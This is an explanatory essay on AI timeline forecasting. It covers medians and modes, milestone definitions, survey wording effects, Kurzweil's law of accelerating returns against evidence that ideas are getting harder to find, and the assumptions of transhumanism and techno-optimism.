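# What determines AI timelines: trends in progress and the assumptions of techno-optimism and transhumanism

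## What an AI timeline is and why the milestone matters

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing the whole job of an AI researcher or changing society as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to decide how soon they will need new laws, safety methods or power stations. The forecasts come from surveys of experts, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes), models of the growth in computing power, or one person's judgement. They differ widely, in good part because they concern different events. In late 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while respondents to a large 2023 survey of AI researchers had expected the automation of every human occupation in the twenty-second century.

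### Median, mode and tails

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when the milestone will arrive, though people usually quote it as a single year. It can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date, which starts near zero today and climbs. The median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is about as likely to arrive before that year as after it. The mode is the most likely year. The tails are the low-probability stretches at either end, where the milestone arrives very soon or very late.

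The median and the mode differ because the distribution of possible arrival dates is lopsided. A milestone that AI has not yet reached cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive in fifty years, in two hundred, or never. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spread the other 43% over later decades. The mode is then 2027 and the median is 2030. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year.

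This has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In November 2025 they added a note to clear up misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

People preparing for the milestone need to know the chance that it arrives early, even if that chance is small. If a safety measure takes five years to build, the chance of arrival within five years matters most, and forecasters who roughly agree about the century can differ widely about that. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 review of forecasts, describes a tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe by a given year that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range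 questions, gave this a median chance of 75% by 2100, and specialists in the field gave it 87%. For 2030, the figures were 1% and 9%, a ninefold difference.

### The milestones in use

A system can have a capability long before it is widely used, and wide use can come before society visibly changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, therefore separates capability, deployment and societal transformation. Most milestones in use concern capability, though their names don't always make that obvious.

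Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't specify what the system can do or how it works. It is also ambiguous about timing, since the milestone could be when such a system first exists or when its effect is visible. Convergence Analysis uses the earlier point, counting AI as transformative once it is capable enough to bring about a change on that scale, even if it is still in the laboratory.

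Human-level AI is the loosest of the terms, and people often use it interchangeably with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can match or outperform people at most of the work that has economic value, in many different fields. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, asks about a stricter milestone called high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

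Other milestones are narrower and concern the work of AI companies. An automated coder can take over all the programming at such a company, while people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher can take over those decisions too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. It also describes a more advanced milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

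These milestones may arrive far apart. A superhuman AI researcher would not need a physical body, and it could exist inside one company with no visible effect on the rest of the economy. Full automation of labour requires advances in robotics as well as software, because it includes jobs such as surgery and truck driving.

### How wording alone moves the date

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the response rate was 15% and the invitation avoided mentioning risk. Respondents received different versions of the questions at random, which makes the survey a decent experiment on the effects of wording.

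*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025, reports that respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. These dates should be almost the same, because an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Yet the occupations date was 75 years later than the tasks date in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023, a gap too large and persistent to attribute to noise.

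Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Respondents who had just pictured the hardest case might well give a later date. Convergence Analysis suspects the word "automation", which sounds like something happening in actual workplaces. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but many plausibly did not. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review such forecasts professionally, describe the occupations figure as one that requires economic deployment.

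The wording affected the early estimates much less than the medians. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2027, and the same chance that they could automate all occupations by 2037. That gap is ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians.

Smaller changes to the question also moved the date. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years, while the other half were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities. For the milestone of all tasks, people who supplied years reached 50% after 17 years, and people who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come during their careers and projecting that rate forward. The median was 19 years. It seems doubtful that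 most of these researchers had a settled date in mind before they were asked.

Each respondent supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts must choose how to turn these into a single curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps, fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which has a long right-hand tail, and took the mean of the curves. The year they report is therefore when the average curve crosses 50%, which may differ from a typical respondent's own median. If one person were certain of 2030 and another of 2130, the average curve would stay at 50% for the century in between.

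The surveys are also becoming dated. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts in 2012 and 2013. The median answer was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The expected date then moved later in AI Impacts' surveys, to 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, before moving earlier, to 2047, in 2023. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent to that survey expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.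 The surveys are now more useful as a record of what researchers believed, and of how much a question can affect its answer, than as a source of dates.

### Inputs, outputs and conditions

After settling on a milestone, a forecaster still needs reasons for choosing one date over another, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of factor. Inputs are the resources used to make AI: compute (the arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, or the hardware that performs them), algorithms, data and researchers' labour. Measured outputs include AI companies' revenue and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Conditions are circumstances that let the inputs keep growing or stop their growth, such as law, war and investors' willingness to lend.

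Outputs are the easiest to observe, so they are good for checking forecasts. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. But there is little room left to measure progress on a benchmark once scores reach 94%, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this state within two years of release. Scores also rise largely because compute and algorithms have improved, so a forecaster who lists "more compute" and "better scores" as separate reasons for an early date may be counting one reason twice. Revenue measures how useful customers find today's AI, but it is also partly an input because it pays for the next round of compute.

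Two of the inputs combine by a simple rule. Algorithmic progress means that a system can reach the same performance with less compute. If better methods halve the compute needed for some level of performance, the effect is the same as having twice the hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, and over any given period:

growth factor of effective compute = growth factor of compute × growth factor of algorithmic efficiency

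Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute then grows eightfold (4 × 2), which is three doublings, two from compute and one from algorithms. At this pace, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, takes a little over three years. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same increase would take ten years.

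The rule is true by definition, but it cannot supply a date by itself. A forecaster must still say how much effective compute the milestone needs and whether effective compute is the bottleneck. The two factors are also not independent in practice, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A shortage of hardware could therefore slow both.

Forecasts tend to mention their conditions only briefly, as assumptions. The AI Impacts question about tasks excludes major disruptions to science, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The overall chance of reaching a milestone also depends on how likely the condition is to hold and on the chance of reaching the milestone if it doesn't. If the chance of reaching a milestone by some date is 70% without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 80%, then the overall chance is 0.8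 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 58%. People who repeat only the 70% are assuming that politics will not slow AI down.

### The present spread of forecasts

Forecasts published between October 2025 and November 2026 give dates ranging from the following year to the following century. Some report how many people expect something rather than how likely anyone thinks it is. For example, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of US adults who expect a given ability by 2030 with the share of staff at the AI company Anthropic who do.

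| Source | Milestone | Forecast | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Sacher and colleagues | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | Expected by 2030 by 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic staff | October 2026 |
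| Sarma and colleagues, on prediction markets and compute-based models | AGI, under varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s | Early 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines able to do all tasks | 50% chance by 2047 | October 2025 (answers from 2023) |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines able to do all occupations | 50% chance by 2116 | October 2025 (answers from 2023) |

Forecasters who consider the whole economy, including the researcher Ege Erdil and the economist William Nordhaus, also think in decades or longer. This view is compatible with the earliest date in the table. Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect factories, hospitals and building sites to need people for decades, if they thought robots, permits and supply chains could not keep up with much faster research.

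## Whether technological progress as a whole is speeding up or slowing down

Some forecasters base their AI timelines on the history of technology as a whole rather than on the inputs to AI. They reason that if progress has been accelerating for centuries, human-level AI should arrive sooner than most people expect, because most people assume the next decade will bring roughly as much change as the last. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made the best-known version of this argument. Economists who study research have found that each new advance takes more work than the one before, which looks like the opposite of acceleration.

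### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that technological progress grows exponentially because each advance helps to make the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design better ones. In a second feedback loop, a technology attracts more money as it gets cheaper and more useful, so the growth rate itself should rise. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

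The essay includes a small model of the process. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

This gives exponential growth at the rate ab. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, it multiplies the right-hand side, and the growth rate itself rises. The result depends on b staying constant, so that a given amount of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If the computing needed for each new piece of knowledge instead rises in proportion to what engineers already know, this cancels the gain in computing power, and knowledge grows by the same amount every year. Evidence is needed to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

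Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines use five kinds of hardware: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil extended the curve and concluded that $1,000 would buy as much computation as a human brain performs by about 2023.

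Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, applies the same idea to the whole of history. A chart of milestones runs from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and the gaps between them shrink from two billion years to fourteen. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. (Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times that rate come to roughly this figure.)

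Kurzweil based his dates for AI on the hardware curve and an assumption about software. He expected personal computers to match the brain's computing power by about 2020, and scientists to have working models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, mostly from scanning the brain and copying its design. By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They could then improve their own designs. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Becker, 2025), a critical account, quotes Kurzweil's two most famous predictions: AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a "Singularity" by 2045, when people merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent.

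### What the milestones can show

The milestone chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of continual acceleration.

However, it is easy to get a straight line on this kind of chart. If someone picks events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and the points lie on a perfect line whatever the events were. People tend to choose events in roughly this way because they know recent history in more detail. Becker raises this objection and lists some missing milestones, including gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. Someone listing milestones in 1900 would probably have found the gaps shrinking towards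 that year.

Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he chose events to suit his theory, so he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists show the same pattern. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it doesn't correct for a bias that all the list-makers share. The lists were also not fully independent, since two of the fifteen came from the physicist Theodore Modis.

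Modis also merged such lists into 28 clusters, which Kurzweil used as further evidence, but Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) assumes that all 28 milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone added is then inversely proportional to the gap that followed it. Modis fitted two curves to these values: an exponential, and the bell-shaped curve that results when total complexity follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Both fit the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. The bell-shaped curve implied new milestones in 2033 and 2078, while the exponential implied five, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis saw no new milestone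 on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy in those years and concluded that the rate of change had peaked.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet or the printing press. That is ten years earlier than the S-curve forecast. Including AI and using newer lists limited to human history moves the next milestone to about 2050–2052. Counting the smartphone and gene editing as well could probably make the exponential fit again. A forecast that depends this much on one person's view of what counts as a milestone is of little use for predicting when anything will happen.

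### S-curves and the next paradigm

Exponential growth in the real world eventually slows. In 1960 a group of researchers noticed that the world's population had been growing faster than exponentially, and calculated, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) uses this case to argue that fast growth today is not evidence that the growth will last. Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve.

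Kurzweil accepts that progress in any single technology eventually levels off. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he claims that a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one runs out, so that a series of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. Computing had already changed paradigms four times.

Four successes are some evidence, but a similar series has ended before. Becker's example is the fastest speed at which a person can travel. For thousands of years it was the speed of a galloping horse, about 35 miles per hour. Trains matched that by 1830, and then cars, aeroplanes and rockets each took over. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, and nobody had gone faster when Becker was writing 55 years later. No new technology had made higher speeds affordable. In computing, Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes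 to replace flat silicon chips, and they haven't. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer Becker interviewed, says the number of transistors in a package is still growing exponentially but the cost per transistor has risen in the latest generations. Kurzweil's chart tracks computing power *per dollar*, so the rising cost per transistor matters more to his argument than the transistor count.

The step from computing to technology in general is the weakest, because a law covering all technology should not have exceptions as large as medicine. Some other technologies did improve exponentially, such as DNA sequencing, which Kurzweil rightly expected to keep getting faster. But he also expected the resolution of brain scans to double every year. At that rate, scans in 2024 would have been about 17 million times sharper than in 2000. According to Becker, non-invasive scans of living people were not appreciably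 sharper. Drugs also became more expensive to develop. Thorstad cites research showing that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

### How Kurzweil's predictions turned out

Kurzweil deserves credit for publishing predictions that others can check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to score 172 of the predictions for 2009, and a second group scored them separately. The technology news site Slashdot reported the results of a similar exercise in 2020, in which 34 volunteers scored 105 predictions for 2019.

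| Predictions for | Scored by | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own assessment is far more generous. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviews 147 predictions for 2009 and counts 127 of them, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Luu notes in *futurist predictions* that people often repeat the 86% figure.

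Part of the gap comes from vague wording. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. A generous judge could count this as correct because chips are hidden inside cars and phones, while a strict one could count it as wrong because people still have laptops on their desks. The scores also lack an obvious baseline. Getting even 30% or 40% of his many specific, surprising predictions right ten years ahead may be better than most people would manage. Still, the scores fell for predictions further ahead, and many of the misses, such as fully convincing virtual reality, came from expecting too much too soon. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that Kurzweil did better on software, including speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks, than on hardware or biology.

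Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up better than most of his other predictions. itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, says that he still stands by 2029. If human-level AI only has to pass for a person in a short text conversation, he has arguably been proved right already. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Whether AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029 is still open. His forecast was eccentric in 2005, but it now falls between the forecast of Lifland and colleagues for a superhuman AI researcher and the survey median of Grace and colleagues for all tasks.

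If AI does reach that level in 2029, this would support Kurzweil's view that growing computing power would bring human-level AI. It would give much less support to the law of accelerating returns, because progress did not follow the route he thought most likely, through detailed brain scans and a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain. Becker puts ordinary personal computers at about a trillion operations per second, one twenty-thousandth of the figure Kurzweil gave for 2023, though graphics chips do considerably better. AI companies have instead made progress by spending billions of dollars on data centres and training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Kurzweil's essay does also mention neural networks, and imagines computers that read all the world's literature.

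The 2045 date for the singularity is much harder to check. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", but Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. The promised gain in intelligence also varies, from a billionfold in the statement Becker quotes to a millionfold in the Hungarian report.

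### The rising cost of each advance

The main evidence on the other side concerns research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple identity:

rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by research effort. The rate of improvement is a percentage, such as the yearly growth in crop yields or in the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. This gives an "effective" number of researchers, which also captures spending on equipment. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would keep a technology improving at a fixed percentage rate forever.

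Moore's law is the clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, which is growth of about 35% a year. That rate hardly changed, but the effective number of researchers needed to sustain it rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or between 6% and 7% a year, which means it halved roughly every ten years.

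Spending on semiconductors rose, but the transistor count kept growing at the same rate because the extra effort went into overcoming harder problems. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's second feedback loop, in which a technology's growth rate should rise as more money flows into it. In his model, b fell about as fast as spending rose.

Other fields show a similar pattern. Thorstad reports that agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of about forty since the 1930s. The US must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

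The measure understates what chip and crop researchers achieve. Chip companies also do research to make their products use less power, and plant scientists do a lot of work to stop new pests from reducing yields. Neither produces a higher transistor count or a bigger harvest. The figure for the whole economy is the roughest, because economic growth depends on much besides research. But measurement problems would have to be enormous, and to have grown steadily worse, to account for an 18-fold or 40-fold fall.

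### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the character of discoveries instead of their cost. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a score called the CD index. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes earlier work on its subject less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it was built on. If later authors cite it together with its references, it has consolidated existing knowledge. The score is:

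CD = (papers citing only the new work − papers citing both the new work and its references) ÷ (all papers citing the new work, its references or both)

If 60 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. Scores run from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues found that the average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because the number of other papers grew.

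Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that data errors produced this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, the formula gives the paper the maximum score of 1 once anyone cites it, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. Such records are more common for older papers, so as their share shrinks over time, the average score falls even if science hasn't changed. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents and found that most of them did contain references, which the database had missed. A plotting mistake had also left these records out of the charts showing the distribution of scores. When they replaced the real citations with random ones but kept the faulty records, they got a similar decline.

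Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing these records, and that the critics' own dataset had even more missing references. The size of the original decline is therefore doubtful, and it is unsettled whether there was a smaller, real one. The dispute may not matter much here, because citation habits have changed a lot since 1945 and the case made by Bloom and colleagues does not depend on citations.

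Two economists had already made a broader argument from living standards. Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its easiest sources of growth, such as free land and the first big expansion of schooling. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) describes electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine as improvements that could happen only once. Gordon calculates that total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, grew about a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. Both books came out before the recent advances in AI, and they are more convincing as accounts of the past fifty years than as forecasts.

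### How both can be true

Much of the disagreement is about how to measure progress. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold, so a doubling in 2014 added about two million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, and took about 18 times the research effort. Productivity per researcher therefore rose by a factor of about 100,000 if measured in transistors added, but fell by a factor of 18 if measured in doublings. Kurzweil could see accelerating returns in the same chips where Bloom and colleagues saw diminishing ones.

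The better measure depends on what people get from the improvement. If every extra transistor were as useful as the last, the first count would be the right one. But Becker cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. For uses like these, it makes more sense to count doublings, which have become more expensive.

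Output can therefore grow steadily, or even speed up, while each advance takes more research, as long as total research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Effort grew that fast for most of the last century, because more people went to university, more countries built up research systems and budgets grew. This cannot go on forever with human researchers alone, since the world's population will probably stop growing this century. Whether AI can take over the work depends on how quickly ideas in AI research itself get harder to find.

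Most of the evidence so far that AI is raising research productivity across science concerns published papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues, examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because productive scientists may simply take up new tools sooner. Publishing three times as many papers also doesn't mean making three times as much progress. Mathematics offers stronger evidence, because each of the open problems that Todd credits AI with solving is an advance in itself. On the measure that Bloom and colleagues use,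 though, the cost of running the AI counts as research effort, so research productivity rises only if results grow faster than total research effort.

The general pace of technology is weak evidence about AI timelines in either direction, because the average can slow down while one field speeds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field making up 5% of the economy goes from improving by 10% a year to improving by 15%, while everything else slows from 1% to 0.5%. The average rate falls from about 1.5% to 1.2%. Someone can therefore expect human-level AI within a few years without believing that medicine, transport and energy are accelerating too. Rising drug development costs are likewise a poor reason to expect it to be decades away.

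A smooth trend such as Moore's law can hide an enormous increase in the effort behind it, and the trend line doesn't show when that growth will end. Anyone who extends a trend in AI therefore needs to know how fast spending, hardware and research staff have been growing, and how long they can keep growing at that rate.

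## What transhumanists and techno-optimists assume about the future

Kurzweil is both a transhumanist and a forecaster, and critics often dismiss short AI timelines as transhumanist hopes presented as predictions. If the critics are right, the forecasts are no more reliable than the philosophy behind them. One way to test this criticism is to separate what transhumanists want from what they expect, and then check which of those expectations a forecast depends on.

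Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but the philosopher Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, dates the modern philosophy to his own 1990 essay. Transhumanists hope to end ageing, increase intelligence and give people more control over their moods. They use "posthuman" for someone so changed that "human" no longer fits. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces these hopes to Enlightenment writers such as the Marquis de Condorcet, who speculated in the 1790s that medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit.

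The movement's first full statement, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), lists seven values. More calls on people to keep improving themselves and their societies without limit, to adopt a "practical optimism", to use technology intelligently, to think rationally and for themselves, and to keep society open. "Extropy" is a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. More uses "practical optimism" to mean acting on positive expectations rather than waiting for God or the state to make things better.

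Techno-optimism is broader than transhumanism, and a techno-optimist need not want to become posthuman. Danaher (2022), in *Techno-Optimism*, defines it as the view that good outweighs bad, or will in future, and that technology does much to make this so. In the strongest form, the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is enough to ensure it. In the weakest form, the good might narrowly prevail, with technology as one important cause among several. Danaher thinks the strong form is indefensible and defends a modest one. The philosopher Peter Königs objects that a techno-optimist only has to believe that technology makes the world better. His definition, unlike Danaher's, includes someone who expects new medicines to improve a world that stays mostly miserable.

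The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is much less cautious than either philosopher in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the best-known recent statement of techno-optimism. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, that everything good depends on economic growth, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

### Wanting a technology and expecting it soon

Danaher argues that any case for techno-optimism needs four premises: a claim about the present or future facts, a standard for what counts as good, a judgment that the good prevails given those facts, and a claim that technology is responsible for this. An AI timeline belongs entirely to the first premise, so the many objections to techno-optimism that concern the other three don't affect it. For example, the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that people get used to improvements and soon feel no happier than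 before. If so, a world with superhuman AI might disappoint everyone, but that wouldn't delay its arrival.

People can also hold the value claim without the factual one. Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira wine and revived a hundred years later to see how America had turned out. As Bostrom recounts, Franklin regretted that he probably lived too early in the history of science for anyone to perfect the method, which was indeed a long way off.

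Max More writes that transhumanism contains "nothing about specific means or schedules". Bostrom likewise writes that it does not depend on radical technologies such as superintelligence or uploading (copying a mind onto a computer). Drugs that improve memory and genetic testing of embryos would be enough to make its questions practical.

In practice, transhumanists and techno-optimists tend to expect big changes soon. In the *Principles of Extropy*, More wrote that the "coming years and decades" would bring enormous changes and transform lives for the better. Andreessen believes that humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff". Danaher has argued, in a reply to the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, that transhumanism needs a commitment to optimism to be a compelling worldview. But someone can be committed to optimism and still expect the good future to take three centuries.

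### The factual case in four premises

The factual case for transformative AI within decades has four premises:

1. Minds can run on machines.
2. People will eventually build whatever is physically possible, if development continues.
3. Known obstacles will yield to effort.
4. This will happen within decades.

Most transhumanists accept the claim about minds because they are functionalists. Functionalists hold that a mental state, such as a belief or a desire, is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, so anything with parts that play the same roles would have the same mental states. More gives the example of a person whose neurons are replaced one by one with synthetic parts that do the same job, and suggests that the same mind might persist throughout.

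The philosopher John Searle gave the classic objection in 1980. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. The person's replies are perfect, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical overview of speculation about AI, cites neuroscientists and others who regard intelligence and consciousness as products of biological evolution that cannot simply be moved to another material.

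A forecaster can reply that Searle's argument doesn't matter for most milestones, because the replies from his room are perfect even without understanding. If a system could do the whole job of an AI researcher while understanding nothing, it would still count as a superhuman AI researcher. So the forecaster only has to assume that machines can do the work. But people who hope to survive by uploading themselves to a computer need the stronger claim, that a program can have a mind, to be true.

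Some objections do apply to the weaker claim. Fisher and Severini (2025) raise the frame problem in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind such forecasts. An intelligent system must pick out what is relevant to a situation without working through an endless list of rules. This was a severe problem for programs built from hand-written rules, but it looks less serious for systems that learn from examples, especially now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, where much of the difficulty is in finding the relevant idea. Judging what is relevant may still be harder when running a hospital ward, because nobody can state that problem as precisely as a mathematical one.

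Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development does not stop. This definition comes from *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The entry's sources include Bostrom's essay "The Future of Humanity" (2009).

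An obvious objection to the conjecture is that people often leave possible things unbuilt because they are too expensive or too unpopular. Andreessen himself gives a good example. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by 2000, and the country never built anything like that number, although engineers already knew how. But the conjecture only claims that possible things will be built "eventually", and if development continues for thousands of years, somebody will probably find a reason to build almost anything useful. This makes the conjecture quite plausible but nearly impossible to test, since any failure so far can count as a delay.

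More is confident that obstacles can be overcome, writing that "the unknown will yield to the ingenious mind". Andreessen's evidence is a list of past successes, where he credits electric lighting with solving darkness and vaccines with solving pandemics. But nearly every problem on the list had already been solved, so we can't tell from it how often effort succeeds. Bostrom's history includes a long failure, the search for longer life. That search goes back at least to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, written in about 1700 BC. The alchemists who joined it never found an elixir of life, though they did find new dyes and better ways of working metal.

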